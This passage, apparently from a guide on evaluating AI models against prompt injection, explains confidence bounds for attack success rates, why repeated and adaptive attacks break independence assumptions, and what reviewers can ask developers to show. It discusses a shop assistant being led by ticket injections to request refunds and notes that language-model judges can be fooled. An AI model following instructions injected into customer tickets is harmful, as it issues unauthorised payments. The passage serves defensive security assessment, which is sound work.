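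The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so the shop would need about 300 clean trials to lower it to 1% and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. If all 85 attacks in a test like Beam's failed, the bound would be about 3.5%.

A low rate can still mean frequent failures if attackers try often. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

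1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

A system that passes 100 independent trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would have about a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next 100 trials.

Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result tells nothing about the next. Real attempts don't behave that way, as the Gray Swan benchmark figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show:

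| Attempts allowed | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost always failed in others. CAISI saw a similar pattern when it repeated each of its five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but if every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 would have been almost certain. For the same reason, running five test tickets 20 times each gives testers 100 trials but much less information than 100 different tickets would.

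An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption in the other direction, by learning from each failure. The 3% bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and the attacker can write a different kind. Running more trials doesn't solve this problem. If Meta-SecAlign's 2% attack success rate had come from all 629 AgentDojo cases, its margin of error would have been about one percentage point, yet the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

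The 63% figure doesn't limit such an attacker either. Someone who finds one ticket that works can send it again, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time. The attacker's success rate would then rise from 1% during the search to 50% or more. Limits on refunds per customer and per day help because they cap the loss after the attacker finds a ticket that works.

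### What a reviewer should ask to see

Developers differ a good deal in what they publish. VentureBeat compared three of them and found only one that gave success rates for repeated attempts (from 1 to 200) and for runs with and without its safeguards. A reviewer assessing an application can ask its developers for more:

- **The inventory, with a test beside each entry.** Gaps show which assumptions rest on somebody's opinion.
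- **Separate results for the model and the software.** The reviewer should see how often the model requested a forbidden action and whether any rule failed when a script made the same request directly.
- **A description of the attackers.** It should state whether they knew the defences, could revise their attacks, and had people among them as well as programs. It should also give the number of attempts allowed for each goal.
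- **Counts, not only percentages.** "0 of 20" and "0 of 2,000" both come out as 0%. The counts should distinguish different attacks from repeats of the same one and list each harmful goal separately.
- **The success rate on ordinary work.** This should come from the same version and settings as the security results, or the developers could report the safety of a strict configuration and the usefulness of a loose one.
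- **How the testers decided that an attack had succeeded.** A record of the payment or email is better than a language model's verdict. Nasr and colleagues found that such verdicts can themselves be fooled, and checked their own successes by hand.
- **The date and everything that has changed since.** A new model, tool or source of text can make an old result irrelevant.

Suppose the shop's developers call the assistant safe because none of 100 test injections led to a refund. The reviewer should first ask how many refunds the model requested. If it requested 30 and the payment system refused them all, the model is easy to mislead but the payment system's rules worked. If it requested none, the injections haven't tested those rules, and the developers need to run the script that submits bad refund requests directly to the payment system.

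If the payment system rejects everything the script sends, the reviewer can accept the narrow claim that no refund goes out unless an employee has approved that exact amount, order and card. The 100 injections show only that those texts failed against that version of the model. Neither test shows that the assistant will never follow instructions in a customer's ticket, so the shop shouldn't approve any new tool whose safety depends on that.
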